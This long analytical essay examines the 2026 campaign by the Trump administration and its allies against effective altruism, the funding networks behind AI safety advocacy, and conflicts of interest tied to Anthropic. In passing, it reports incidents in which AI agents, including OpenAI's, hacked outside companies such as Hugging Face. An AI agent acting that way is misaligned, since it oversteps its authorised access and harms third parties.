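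Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position and that Hegseth lacked the legal authority he claimed. A government lawyer partly conceded the legal point, telling a federal court that the post had no legal effect, S&P Global reported. By then, however, the department had made a formal designation, dated 3 March.

Later that month Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation. According to Breaking Defense, she wrote that the government's stated reasons appeared to be "pretextual" and that its "real motive was unlawful retaliation". In August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. The government was expected to contest the ruling, and the administration's supporters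 would point out that Lin is a Biden appointee. Her ruling concerned whether the punishment was lawful, so it does not settle whether effective altruism shaped Anthropic's terms.

Members of the movement reacted differently to Hegseth's attack. One commenter under the forum post said they had "never been more proud" to belong. Another warned that effective altruism now had a public relations problem with half the American political spectrum. This commenter thought the problem was unnecessary, because conservatives had no special reason to oppose work on AI alignment.

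### Conservatives under suspicion

The second commenter was partly right, because some of Trump's most loyal supporters also wanted controls on AI. In May 2026 a group called Humans First published a letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful new models before companies released them. More than 60 Trump loyalists signed it, including Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist. Their request went further than SB 53, which requires companies to disclose information but not to get permission.

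The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists' role in founding Humans First had led some Trump allies to suspect "astroturf", a campaign that rich interests design to look like a grassroots movement. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, argued that effective altruism had infiltrated the right. Sacks shared Schachtel's article and attacked Humans First himself.

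Even if effective altruists helped to start Humans First, the signatories could still have meant what they signed. Astroturfing normally depends on hiding who is speaking, but Bannon and the others are public figures who signed the letter in their own names. The reasonable question was who paid the group's staff. Trump would learn from the answer how much organised money was behind the letter, but not whether to test new models. By this stage, conservatives who asked for AI regulation had to show that they had not got the idea from effective altruists.

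### September 2026

In September, after several incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside companies, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Altman and Musk quickly agreed. Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner. On social media he grouped the fears with "Russiagate" and his impeachments.

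The Defense Department's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", appeared within the same few days on @DoWCTO, an account named for the department's chief technology officer. Emil Michael, who holds that post, repeated the message on Fox News, saying the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, no longer czar but still a Trump adviser, said again that groups linked to effective altruism belonged to what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and were promoting regulation that could weaken America against other countries.

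These statements were part of a wider online effort. Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The article included an image that @DoWCTO had posted. In another message, the Pentagon promised that the United States "will NEVER be an effective-altruist country", according to *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial reprinted by Hindustan Times.

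Anonymous accounts had already been mocking "doomers" for about a year. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, linked several of them to Leading the Future, a political fund with ties to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One, called "Doomers are dumb", began with generic jokes and switched to AI in October 2025. On the same day, the account of a self-proclaimed AI sceptic called "Jonathan Doomer" also started posting about AI, and the two argued with each other. Johnston runs a watchdog group that campaigns against OpenAI's conduct, so he had his own interest in the story. If the link is right, people who accused AI safety groups of hiding their donors were concealing their own identities behind invented characters. That effort was private and secret, whereas the administration posted under its own name in September.

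*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) made the campaign look slightly more concentrated than it was. It quoted Hegseth's "sanctimonious rhetoric" next to the September posts without giving a date, though Hegseth had written those words seven months earlier about a contract. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in The New Republic, made the department's post look more isolated than it was by calling it "seemingly unprompted", when it came within days of the industry's most prominent calls to slow down.

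That timing is good evidence of the attacks' purpose. Forlini argued that opponents of regulation were attacking effective altruism to discredit public worry about AI before it turned into legislation. She also identified two reasons for the administration to fear a slowdown: China might catch up, and the stock market depended heavily on AI companies. Trump's officials would probably accept most of this description, since they openly opposed the rules and believed the people asking for them were wrong.

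The critics' choice of effective altruism as a target is harder to explain. Altman had also asked for slower AI development, though the investors who defended him in 2023 blamed effective altruism for his removal from OpenAI. Musk had asked for it too, and nobody in the administration called him an effective altruist. People with very different histories had reached a similar conclusion after the same incidents, so one movement's beliefs and donors could explain only some of the calls for a slowdown.

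### The memo

The following week, a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and published parts of it on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote the memo for Trump to read. Later accounts were less clear about who wrote it. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) called it "a White House memo", which makes it sound like official policy.

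The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". It accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans. The shrimp line refers to discussions among effective altruists about whether shrimp can suffer. The memo also lists abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", subjects likely to alarm a conservative reader.

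Amodei is the memo's main target. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it names him and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. The personal ties are real. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, now works at Anthropic and once shared a home with Dario, according to AFP and The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. Curi and Caputo overstate Open Philanthropy's focus when they describe it as a philanthropy "dedicated to AI safety", since only about an eighth of its giving went to AI safety.

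Both Amodeis reject the label. Daniela said in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology", and Dario has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member. These denials don't rule out close ties, because a person can share a movement's friends, donors and main worry without using its name. But Curi and Caputo found that the memo doesn't directly tie Dario to the beliefs it presents as most shocking, which concern abortion, animal rights and legal protection for machines. Readers have to infer the connection from seeing them in the same document.

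The memo uses Bankman-Fried in the same way, mentioning him without linking him to its other charges. In 2022 critics had argued that his reasoning about risk explained both his fraud and his interest in AI, but the memo leaves that argument out. The parts that Curi and Caputo quote also discuss money less than Sacks did in 2025. The complaint had moved from who paid for AI safety to what sort of people believed in it.

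The memo is right that effective altruists try to count a foreigner's life as much as a compatriot's, and a president elected on the promise of "America First" can reasonably object. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose work inspired the movement, replied in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) with figures from GiveWell, whose recommended charities have received $1.4 billion and expect to save more than 340,000 lives. He regards that as something to be proud of. Most of those lives are in poor countries, which confirms the memo's description. Singer disputes only whether it is a fault, and that disagreement has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

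The Economist complained in an editorial that such critics preferred "to play the nerd than the ball", attacking effective altruists rather than their argument. But it also called the movement dangerous as well as admirable, and pointed out that effective altruists who helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic in order to control AI had probably accelerated it by creating more competition. This criticism is more damaging than any about shrimp, because it judges the movement by its own aim.

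Curi and Caputo also reported an electoral motive. Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy opponent during the midterm elections, because of both his politics and his warnings. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting between the two men because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. The dispute came at a bad time for Anthropic, which was preparing to go public.

The movement stayed in public view despite the attention. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that people were now "curious to learn about us", and he cited attendance at a New York conference the month before as a sign of recovery after the FTX years. He also admitted that "our ideas are just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith. His optimism is unsurprising, since his organisation exists to promote the movement.

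### The charge from the left and the charge from the right

Gebru, Raji and Venkatasubramanian would disagree with Trump about almost everything, yet some of their complaints about AI safety reappear in the attacks of 2026. A side-by-side comparison shows the differences most clearly.

| | Critics on the left, 2023 | Critics on the right, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What fear of AI does | Distracts lawmakers from bias, lost privacy and exploited workers | Slows American companies and helps China |
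| Who gains from it | Large AI companies and their billionaire backers | America's rivals and, for Sacks, Anthropic |
| Whom effective altruists neglect | People whom AI already harms | American citizens and families |
| What to do | Regulate the systems already in use | Add as few new rules as possible |

Both sides start from the belief that the danger is imaginary, or at least far too speculative to guide policy. Venkatasubramanian compared it to science fiction and Trump called it a hoax. Anyone who believes this needs another explanation for why so many people are worried, and the influence of a few rich donors is an easy one. Readers who think the danger might be real have much less need for that explanation.

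They also both allege regulatory capture. Critics accused OpenAI of it in 2023 for supporting licensing, and Sacks made nearly the same accusation against Anthropic two years later. But left-wing critics wanted the government to replace the industry's preferred rules with tougher ones, while Sacks wanted to stop the states from making rules. The accusation can serve either purpose because it concerns who benefits from a rule, not which rule would be better.

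Critics on both sides also use religious language. Gebru suspected that Bengio had adopted something like a "secular religion". The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* calls the movement a "secular cult" that ranks usefulness above "family, God, country and truth itself", and the New York Post called it a "wacky cult". Some of the underlying observations are fair. Effective altruists have their own vocabulary, often recruit students, and in many cases live and work together. But a small group with odd habits can be right about a technology it has studied for years, so these traits don't show whether its warnings are accurate.

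The complaint about future people has the most substantial arguments on both sides. The memo accuses effective altruists of putting hypothetical people before the living, and Torres had said much the same in 2022. The criticism is fair for some longtermists, but Amodei called for a slower pace after AI agents had already carried out attacks.

Gebru's complaint that effective altruists overlooked workers in Kenya contradicts the memo's complaint that they care too much about foreigners. Both complaints have some support, because the movement gives large sums to global health in Africa while its AI programme has paid little attention to the people who label data there. Critics who target every cause effective altruists have funded can always find some that offend their own audience.

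The left did not defend effective altruism after Trump attacked it. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) wrote that the movement's excesses went far beyond the "AI doomerism" that had annoyed Trump. Gyauch-Lewis argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced effective altruism because it justified hoarding wealth. Some Democrats went further. One donor to the party told Curi and Caputo that the movement's claims about AI safety were "bullshit", though the donor was an entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company and so had a financial reason to hope the claims were false.

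### From "doomers" to foreign agents

Trump added an accusation that Bordelon's critics had never made. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes a post in which he grouped people who fear AI with opponents of data centres and people who warned about climate change. He called them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised that Americans would soon find out they were "working for people that do not have the best interests of the United States", but he did not say who those people were.

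The idea came from a separate argument about data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies need. Local opposition to them had grown over the summer in both Republican and Democratic areas. Hindustan Times' *Upset About Data Centers?* reports that technology executives, and then officials, began to suggest that China was behind the opposition. Trump said that China "could not be happier" with the movement, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dismissed worries about data centres' water use as "propaganda by our adversaries".

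Some foreign activity was real. OpenAI said in June that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that supported covert attempts to influence American debate about AI. One cluster produced posts that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills rather than warning of human extinction. OpenAI said the operators had exploited existing disputes, and it did not describe ordinary opponents as foreign agents. In August, X found a network of about 200,000 suspected fake Chinese accounts, of which about 200 were posting about data centres.

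No congressional committee or federal agency appears to have announced an inquiry into effective altruism's funders by December 2026. Cruz's 2024 letter to RAND, one of their grantees, came closest to examining their funding, but he was then in the minority, and the letter was about RAND's role in Biden's executive order.

The closest equivalent in 2026 was a letter of 22 September about different donors. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) describes the letter from a strongly pro-Trump position. Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House's tax-writing committee and select committee on China, asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service to investigate tax-exempt groups that campaigned against data centres. They focused on Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire based in Shanghai. According to the letter, $278 million from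 a network linked to him had reached US campaign groups through shell companies and an anonymous donor-advised fund. Three of the groups had refused to give documents to Congress, and subpoenas followed in July.

Singham's network is on the socialist left, and RedState reports no connection between it and Moskovitz, Tallinn or any other major donor to AI safety. The two stories overlap only on donor-advised funds. Smith and Moolenaar asked whether such funds had concealed where the money came from, and almost half of Horizon's recorded grants between 2022 and 2024 came through organisations that manage them. Donor-advised funds are legal and common in American philanthropy. They hide the names of foreign and domestic donors alike, so their use doesn't show that money came from abroad.

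## Does the money trail show a coordinated influence operation?

People who know each other and take money from the same donors don't necessarily make up an influence operation. At least one of these conditions should also hold:

- A funder directs what its grantees say or which policies they support.
- Someone hides who is paying for a message.
- Groups agree on a message and then present themselves as independent voices.

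Ordinary political movements share staff, plan campaigns and ask rich supporters for money, and few people object when trade unions or churches do this openly. Public records show that a few donors fund a large share of AI safety organisations, that at least one grant was for common messaging, and that some publicity was planned. Nobody appears to have produced a document in which a donor orders a grantee to take a position.

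### Three maps of the network

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the writer whose research Sacks cited, wrote in Techdirt in 2023 that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on work on existential risk from AI. She added up grants listed on the funders' own websites and in two public collections of donation records, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Her total excluded work on present harms such as bias and loss of privacy.

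By November 2025 her total was more than $1 billion. That increase is plausible, since Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 total $519 million, though they include some security work she might not have counted. Her map covers hundreds of university labs, non-profits and blogs. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she held Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried responsible for the spread of these organisations. She told Roytburg that the result was "top down" and not a grassroots movement.

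Her totals are better supported than that conclusion. Grant records can't show whether a donor funded people who were already worried about AI or paid people to become worried. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2000, long before Open Philanthropy existed. But Horizon might never have opened without Open Philanthropy's money, so "top down" describes some groups much better than others.

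DataRepublican, a conservative writer known for tracing grants between non-profits, announced a map of effective altruism in September 2026. A post on X prompted it, written by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. DataRepublican wrote that the label "effective altruism" kept coming up as conservatives looked into who was funding the calls for an AI slowdown.

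The announcement's case rests mostly on what effective altruists believe. According to the announcement, they multiply any chance of extinction by an enormous loss, so they will accept almost any means of stopping AI, including an alliance with China. They also wouldn't mind conflicts of interest, it says, because they want their own people in charge of both AI development and AI safety. At most, these beliefs would give them a motive. The two claims are also hard to reconcile, since people determined to stop AI by almost any means would be unlikely to spend their careers building it at Anthropic.

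The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed accusation in October 2026. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown, and set out the following sequence:

1. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Two days later, the congressmen Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI bills.
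2. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development.
3. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published a 91-page investigation of the hack.
4. Two weeks later Coxon resigned, and on 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace.

The newspaper looked for personal or financial ties between effective altruism and the people involved at each step, and found many. But a serious hack could lead to bills, letters, investigations and resignations without anyone planning the sequence. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of the FRONTIER Act, which suggests he had been working on it before the hack. The newspaper also conceded that the slowdown might well reduce the risk, and it ended by questioning the movement's "ultimate motives" without saying what they were.

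### Checking one chain of links

The newspaper's clearest claim about money concerns the open letter, which two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The newspaper wrote that Tallinn founded and currently leads both.

| Claim | Primary record |
|---|---|
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode | Correct. Encode received $516,000 in the 2025 round |
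| Tallinn founded the fund | Partly correct. Andrew Critch, a mathematician, established it with Tallinn's support |
| Tallinn leads the fund | Wrong. Ethan Ashkie runs the company that operates it |
| Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute | Partly correct. He is one of several co-founders |
| Tallinn leads the institute | Wrong. Anthony Aguirre is president and chief executive, and Max Tegmark chairs the board |

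The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* listed Tallinn as one of five board members in early 2025. The institute has its own leaders and got most of its wealth from Buterin, so it is a mistake to treat its support as simply Tallinn's and count two funders as one.

The error about the Survival and Flourishing Fund is less important, because Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round and had final authority over its grants, whatever his title. He gave Encode a grant for general support the year before the hack, so the grant doesn't show that he asked for the letter.

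The links to Guidelight are weaker. Page Hedley, one of its leaders, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. But the Future Fund closed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley took the job. The newspaper also mentions that Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015. This is reasonable evidence that he knows the movement, but anyone can open an account there.

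Some stronger links don't appear in the article. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $775,000 from Tallinn for METR in 2026, plus up to $1.4 million if other donors matched it. It also recommended $1.3 million for the AI Futures Project, whose head, Daniel Kokotajlo, was among the first to repost Coxon's thread. Both grants are better evidence of possible influence than the newspaper's report that Redwood's founder once dated Caroline Ellison.

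### How often would links turn up by chance?

A link is informative only if it would be less likely without coordination. Take an invented field in which one funder supports 60% of the organisations, and a person who has worked at three organisations picked at random. The chance that the funder supports none of the three is:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

The chance of at least one link is therefore 1 − 0.064, or about 94%. An investigator who checks ten such people should expect to link about nine of them to the funder, and has a 52% chance of linking all ten. An investigator who also counts a former flatmate, a partner and three friends at other organisations has eight chances per person, which raises the chance of at least one link to 99.9%.

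Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that someone belongs to a coordinated campaign, and assumes that every member has a link to the funder. Finding a link raises the reader's estimate to only about 21%, because 94% of people outside the campaign would have one too.

In practice, someone who starts at a funded organisation will often move to another, and someone who starts elsewhere may never join one. In the extreme case, where each person works only at funded organisations or only at unfunded ones, the chance of a link falls to 60%. Finding a link then raises the estimated probability of coordination from 20% to about 29%, which still leaves it unlikely.

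The same method can implicate almost anyone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list includes a grant from Tallinn to a Stanford University project on software verification, so the students who write The Stanford Review attend a university that takes his money. Nobody would conclude from this that he influences the newspaper.

### Was Coxon's resignation planned?

At least some of the publicity was coordinated. According to The Stanford Review, The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Kokotajlo and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel.

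The newspaper interview had been online for 18 minutes by then, so the reposters could have read it and gone looking for his account, but it is more likely that someone had told them to expect the thread. People who resign in protest often arrange an interview and alert sympathetic colleagues, so advance notice would be far from proof that a donor arranged the resignation. If Encode did help him, it should say so, because many readers would have taken Calvin's repost as a spontaneous reaction.

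The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, went further and argued that Coxon had joined Anthropic intending to quit. Its evidence was his short time at the company and the exclusive interview, but a new employee can also leave quickly because the job alarms him. The site also complained that the Journal mentioned his short tenure only in the tenth paragraph. That complaint was fair, because readers needed that fact to judge how much he knew.

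Planning doesn't explain the size of the audience either. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million in 48 hours. If the movement's donors could produce a viral warning at will, they had good reason to do it earlier. Coxon wrote after AI agents had hacked a real company, and his thread cited the attack, which probably brought him more readers than three early reposts did.

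### What the donors paid for

Grant conditions are better evidence than personal histories of whether a funder directs its grantees. Nearly every entry on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list is for "general support", which lets the grantee decide how to use the money. The fund's evaluators can also recommend work outside Tallinn's stated priorities. A grantee who wants another grant next year may still avoid annoying Tallinn, and there would be no written instruction to show that pressure.

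Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has evaluated applications for the fund three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that he had worked well beyond the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising applicant, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. This doesn't sound like a donor managing a campaign in detail, but it does suggest a different problem, which is that a hurried evaluator may prefer people he already knows.

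The 2025 round had a possible conflict of interest of this kind. Two of the six evaluators in its main group, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, help run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was recommended for $1.6 million. But the main group recommended only $46,000 of that, and a separate group of three evaluators, including Mowshowitz, recommended the other $1.56 million. Most of the total depended on matching gifts from outside donors.

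Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a related complaint from the left, that a movement that promised to help distant strangers increasingly gives its money to other effective altruists. It points out that Manifund, a fundraising platform in the movement, recently hired Ellison after her prison sentence. This charge of insularity is hard to reconcile with the idea of a propaganda campaign, which would have to spend heavily on people outside the movement.

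Tallinn has a more direct route to influence at the Center for AI Safety. He sat on its board as of December 2023, according to SCAI's conference biography *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), and has since helped to fund it. Board members have formal authority over an organisation, beyond a donor's power to threaten to stop giving. His seat is public and doesn't show that he wrote the center's positions, but it means the center can't claim to be wholly independent of him.

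There is also evidence of coordinated messaging. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt reports that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community". The documentary she discusses presents Tristan Harris, the center's co-founder, as standing between people who fear AI and people who want to accelerate it. Viewers who thought he was neutral would have wanted to know about this grant.

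"Messaging cohesion" could simply mean agreeing on clearer terms, and the institute campaigns for AI regulation under its own name. But a funder paid to make separate organisations sound more alike, and a film then presented one of their leaders as a moderate. The evidence doesn't show whether Harris changed what he said because of the money.

Journalism raises a similar problem of disclosure. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI, and Tallinn gave it $807,000 in 2026. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* accuses Tarbell of buying alarming coverage at an average of more than $7,600 an article, with some grants as high as $20,000. These figures come from Tarbell's own published accounts, so the programme isn't secret, but most newspaper readers never look at those accounts. An article would meet a reasonable standard of disclosure only if it named Tarbell beside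 the reporter's name.

The closest thing to covert lobbying is Alstott's 2023 licensing plan, but nothing in his email shows that a donor asked him to promote it.

### Grantees who disagree

A centrally run operation should produce fairly consistent demands, but grants from Tallinn and Moskovitz went to groups that want very different things. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.5 million from the two for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful models. Moskovitz's share was $480,000, although he had invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to halt training.

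In the same round, the two men gave $1.04 million to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Its fellows have included Dean Ball, who opposed California's SB 1047 and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tallinn also gave $295,000 to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies.

No funding record could count against the explanation that a donor supported both sides to look neutral, because that explanation fits any set of grants.

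People in this network also disagree about Anthropic and about licensing, which Alstott and Scharre supported and Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed. Coxon accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and four days later its chief executive called for a slowdown. The Stanford Review treats the accusation and the call as parts of one plan, which would mean that Anthropic's leaders helped arrange, or were willing to tolerate, a damaging attack on their company shortly before its stock market listing.

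The sharpest dispute over legislation in 2026 was over the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing center. In exchange, it would have stopped states from enforcing many of their own rules on AI development.

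Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, liked Obernolte's draft and thought its safety gains were real. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the Public First political network, ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that the advertisements didn't mention safety and instead linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings. The Stanford Review pointed to Obernolte's donations from Anthropic as evidence of the network's reach, yet a leading group in that network campaigned against his draft.

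Leicht's essay also contains the best evidence for the critics. He says a handful of organisations dominate AI safety advocacy in Washington and most of them follow the same tactics. But he attributes this to strategy. The groups expect to win a better law by waiting, and they have allied with unions, child safety campaigners and populists who would never accept the proposed exchange. A politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with those allies may face advertisements rather than attempts at persuasion. This is coordination, and it affects legislation, but Leicht doesn't suggest that a donor imposed it.

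The wider movement is even less united. Olvera (2026), a member who wants to defend the movement, says in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many effective altruists, even in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone, and that much of the movement stayed quiet during the attacks of 2026. Members also told AFP that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson. That is true, but it answers only part of the charge, because a few donors can greatly influence a movement without leading it.

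### How does industry money compare?

Critics have claimed very large totals for effective altruist influence. The Bull Moose Project, a right-wing advocacy group, claims that groups backed by Anthropic have spent $6 billion in support of Democrats and left-wing causes. Earlier estimates of Open Philanthropy's giving imply that it had spent about $2.8 billion on all its causes by the start of 2025, with global health the largest. Even if all of that giving is counted as support for left-wing causes, the $6 billion total is hard to reach.

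Technology companies also spend heavily in Washington. The sums below cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Money | Amount | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security, 2025 | $351M | The funder publishes its total and many individual grants |
| Leading the Future, raised in 2025 | $125M | A super PAC must name its donors in federal filings |
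| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round, 2026 | $63.6M | Donor, recipient and purpose of each listed grant |
| Horizon's recorded grants, 2022–2024 | $30.1M | Almost half came through donor-advised funds |
| Meta, federal lobbying, 2024 | about $24M | Quarterly reports; covers all issues, not only AI |
| Anthropic to Public First Action, February 2026 | $20M | Anthropic announced the gift; the group need not name its donors |

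The philanthropists' total is the largest, but much of it pays for research and training, and foundations can't contribute to political campaigns. The companies and investors who want fewer rules have the advantage in elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised about six times as much in 2025 as Anthropic gave to Public First Action in February 2026. Public First Action has other donors too, so the gap between the two groups may be smaller. Sacks also has his own AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

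In December 2023 Bordelon reported in Politico that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These companies had a direct commercial interest in the laws that Congress was considering, so the objections to Horizon apply at least as strongly to them. Both programmes have the weakness that a visitor to a Senate office meets an expert from a respectable non-profit and may never learn who pays the expert's salary.

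Disclosure is imperfect on both sides. Public First Action is a non-profit that can keep its donors' names private and pass money to super PACs. According to the Stanford Review, Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, which supplies most of the money for a super PAC called Jobs and Democracy. A voter who checks that super PAC's filings would see Public First's name but would need another source to trace the money to Anthropic.

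Leading the Future discloses its donors, but it may have been behind the anonymous anti-"doomer" accounts that Lorenz and Johnston linked to it. If so, that campaign combined hidden sponsorship with a staged argument and fits the definition of an influence operation better than anything in the three maps of effective altruism.

The balance of money may soon change. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) estimated that stock market listings by the big AI companies could release well over $100 billion in shares that their owners have pledged to philanthropy, and expected much of it to pass through a few grant-makers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview. That would give a few advisers far more influence than they have had. Leicht wants the new donors to fund a wider range of groups, including some that would have supported the Trahan–Obernolte draft. He worries that Washington has so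 few established advocacy groups that most of the money will go to the ones that opposed the draft.

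## Did the funders stand to profit?

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part in it, according to Anthropic. The two leading donors to AI safety had both bought shares in a company that safety rules might help or harm. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose philanthropy had indirectly paid a White House official, also invested in the round.

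A donor in that position has a conflict of interest, whatever he intends. To show that money drove the advocacy, a critic also needs evidence that the advocacy would make the company more valuable and that the donor could keep the gain.

### Who could gain?

| Tie | Who could gain, and how much | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30M grant to OpenAI, 2017 | Nobody directly; the grant bought no shares | No. The board seat that came with it ended in 2021 |
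| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, 2021 | Moskovitz and Tuna until early 2025, then a non-profit; between $500M and several billion | Yes, through the non-profit |
| Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy grants, on Anthropic's board | Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest | No. He left in May 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | Their household; more than $20 billion | Yes. He has also worked at Anthropic since 2025 |
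| Jason Matheny, head of RAND, on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | RAND called him "financially disinterested" | No. He left in December 2023 |

OpenAI was still a non-profit in 2017, so it had no shares to sell. Open Philanthropy wanted influence instead. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, and that Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. It had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable organisations largely on the advice of its technical advisers. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships on the grant page, but its reliance on advice from OpenAI's employees left it badly placed to judge OpenAI.

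It is hard to say what the board seat achieved. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, wrote that it is "pretty tough" to establish what any one director changed. Separately, OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. Adam D'Angelo, one of the OpenAI directors who later voted to remove Altman, also sat on Asana's board.

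Karnofsky's marriage is the most serious of these ties. In 2023 he was directing Open Philanthropy's AI strategy while his wife was president of a leading AI company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that she held about 241 million shares before the stock market listing, a figure that includes some options and stock units belonging to Karnofsky. The shares were worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price. When Bordelon asked about conflicts of interest in 2023, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it was "misguided" to think that his organisation, its funders or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests". He may have been right about their motives, but Karnofsky's household had a great deal to gain. Bordelon reported the marriage but did not identify any decision Karnofsky had made to benefit his wife's company.

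Other staff have followed Karnofsky to Anthropic. Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of the company's Claude models. A grant-maker who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to offend the company, even if they own no shares in it.

Muehlhauser gave up his board seat to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. Matheny's position was more delicate because he had told a House committee and written in The Washington Post that advanced AI should be licensed. The trust he joined can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, and Anthropic says its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Matheny left the trust after about three months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

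Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can depend on the same donors without owning shares. In 2024 the trustees included Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a global health charity. Moskovitz and Tuna have given Evidence Action $206 million, according to Forbes India. That doesn't give either trustee a reason to raise Anthropic's share price, but some trustees came from the same small circle as the company leaders they are supposed to check.

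### Moskovitz's shares

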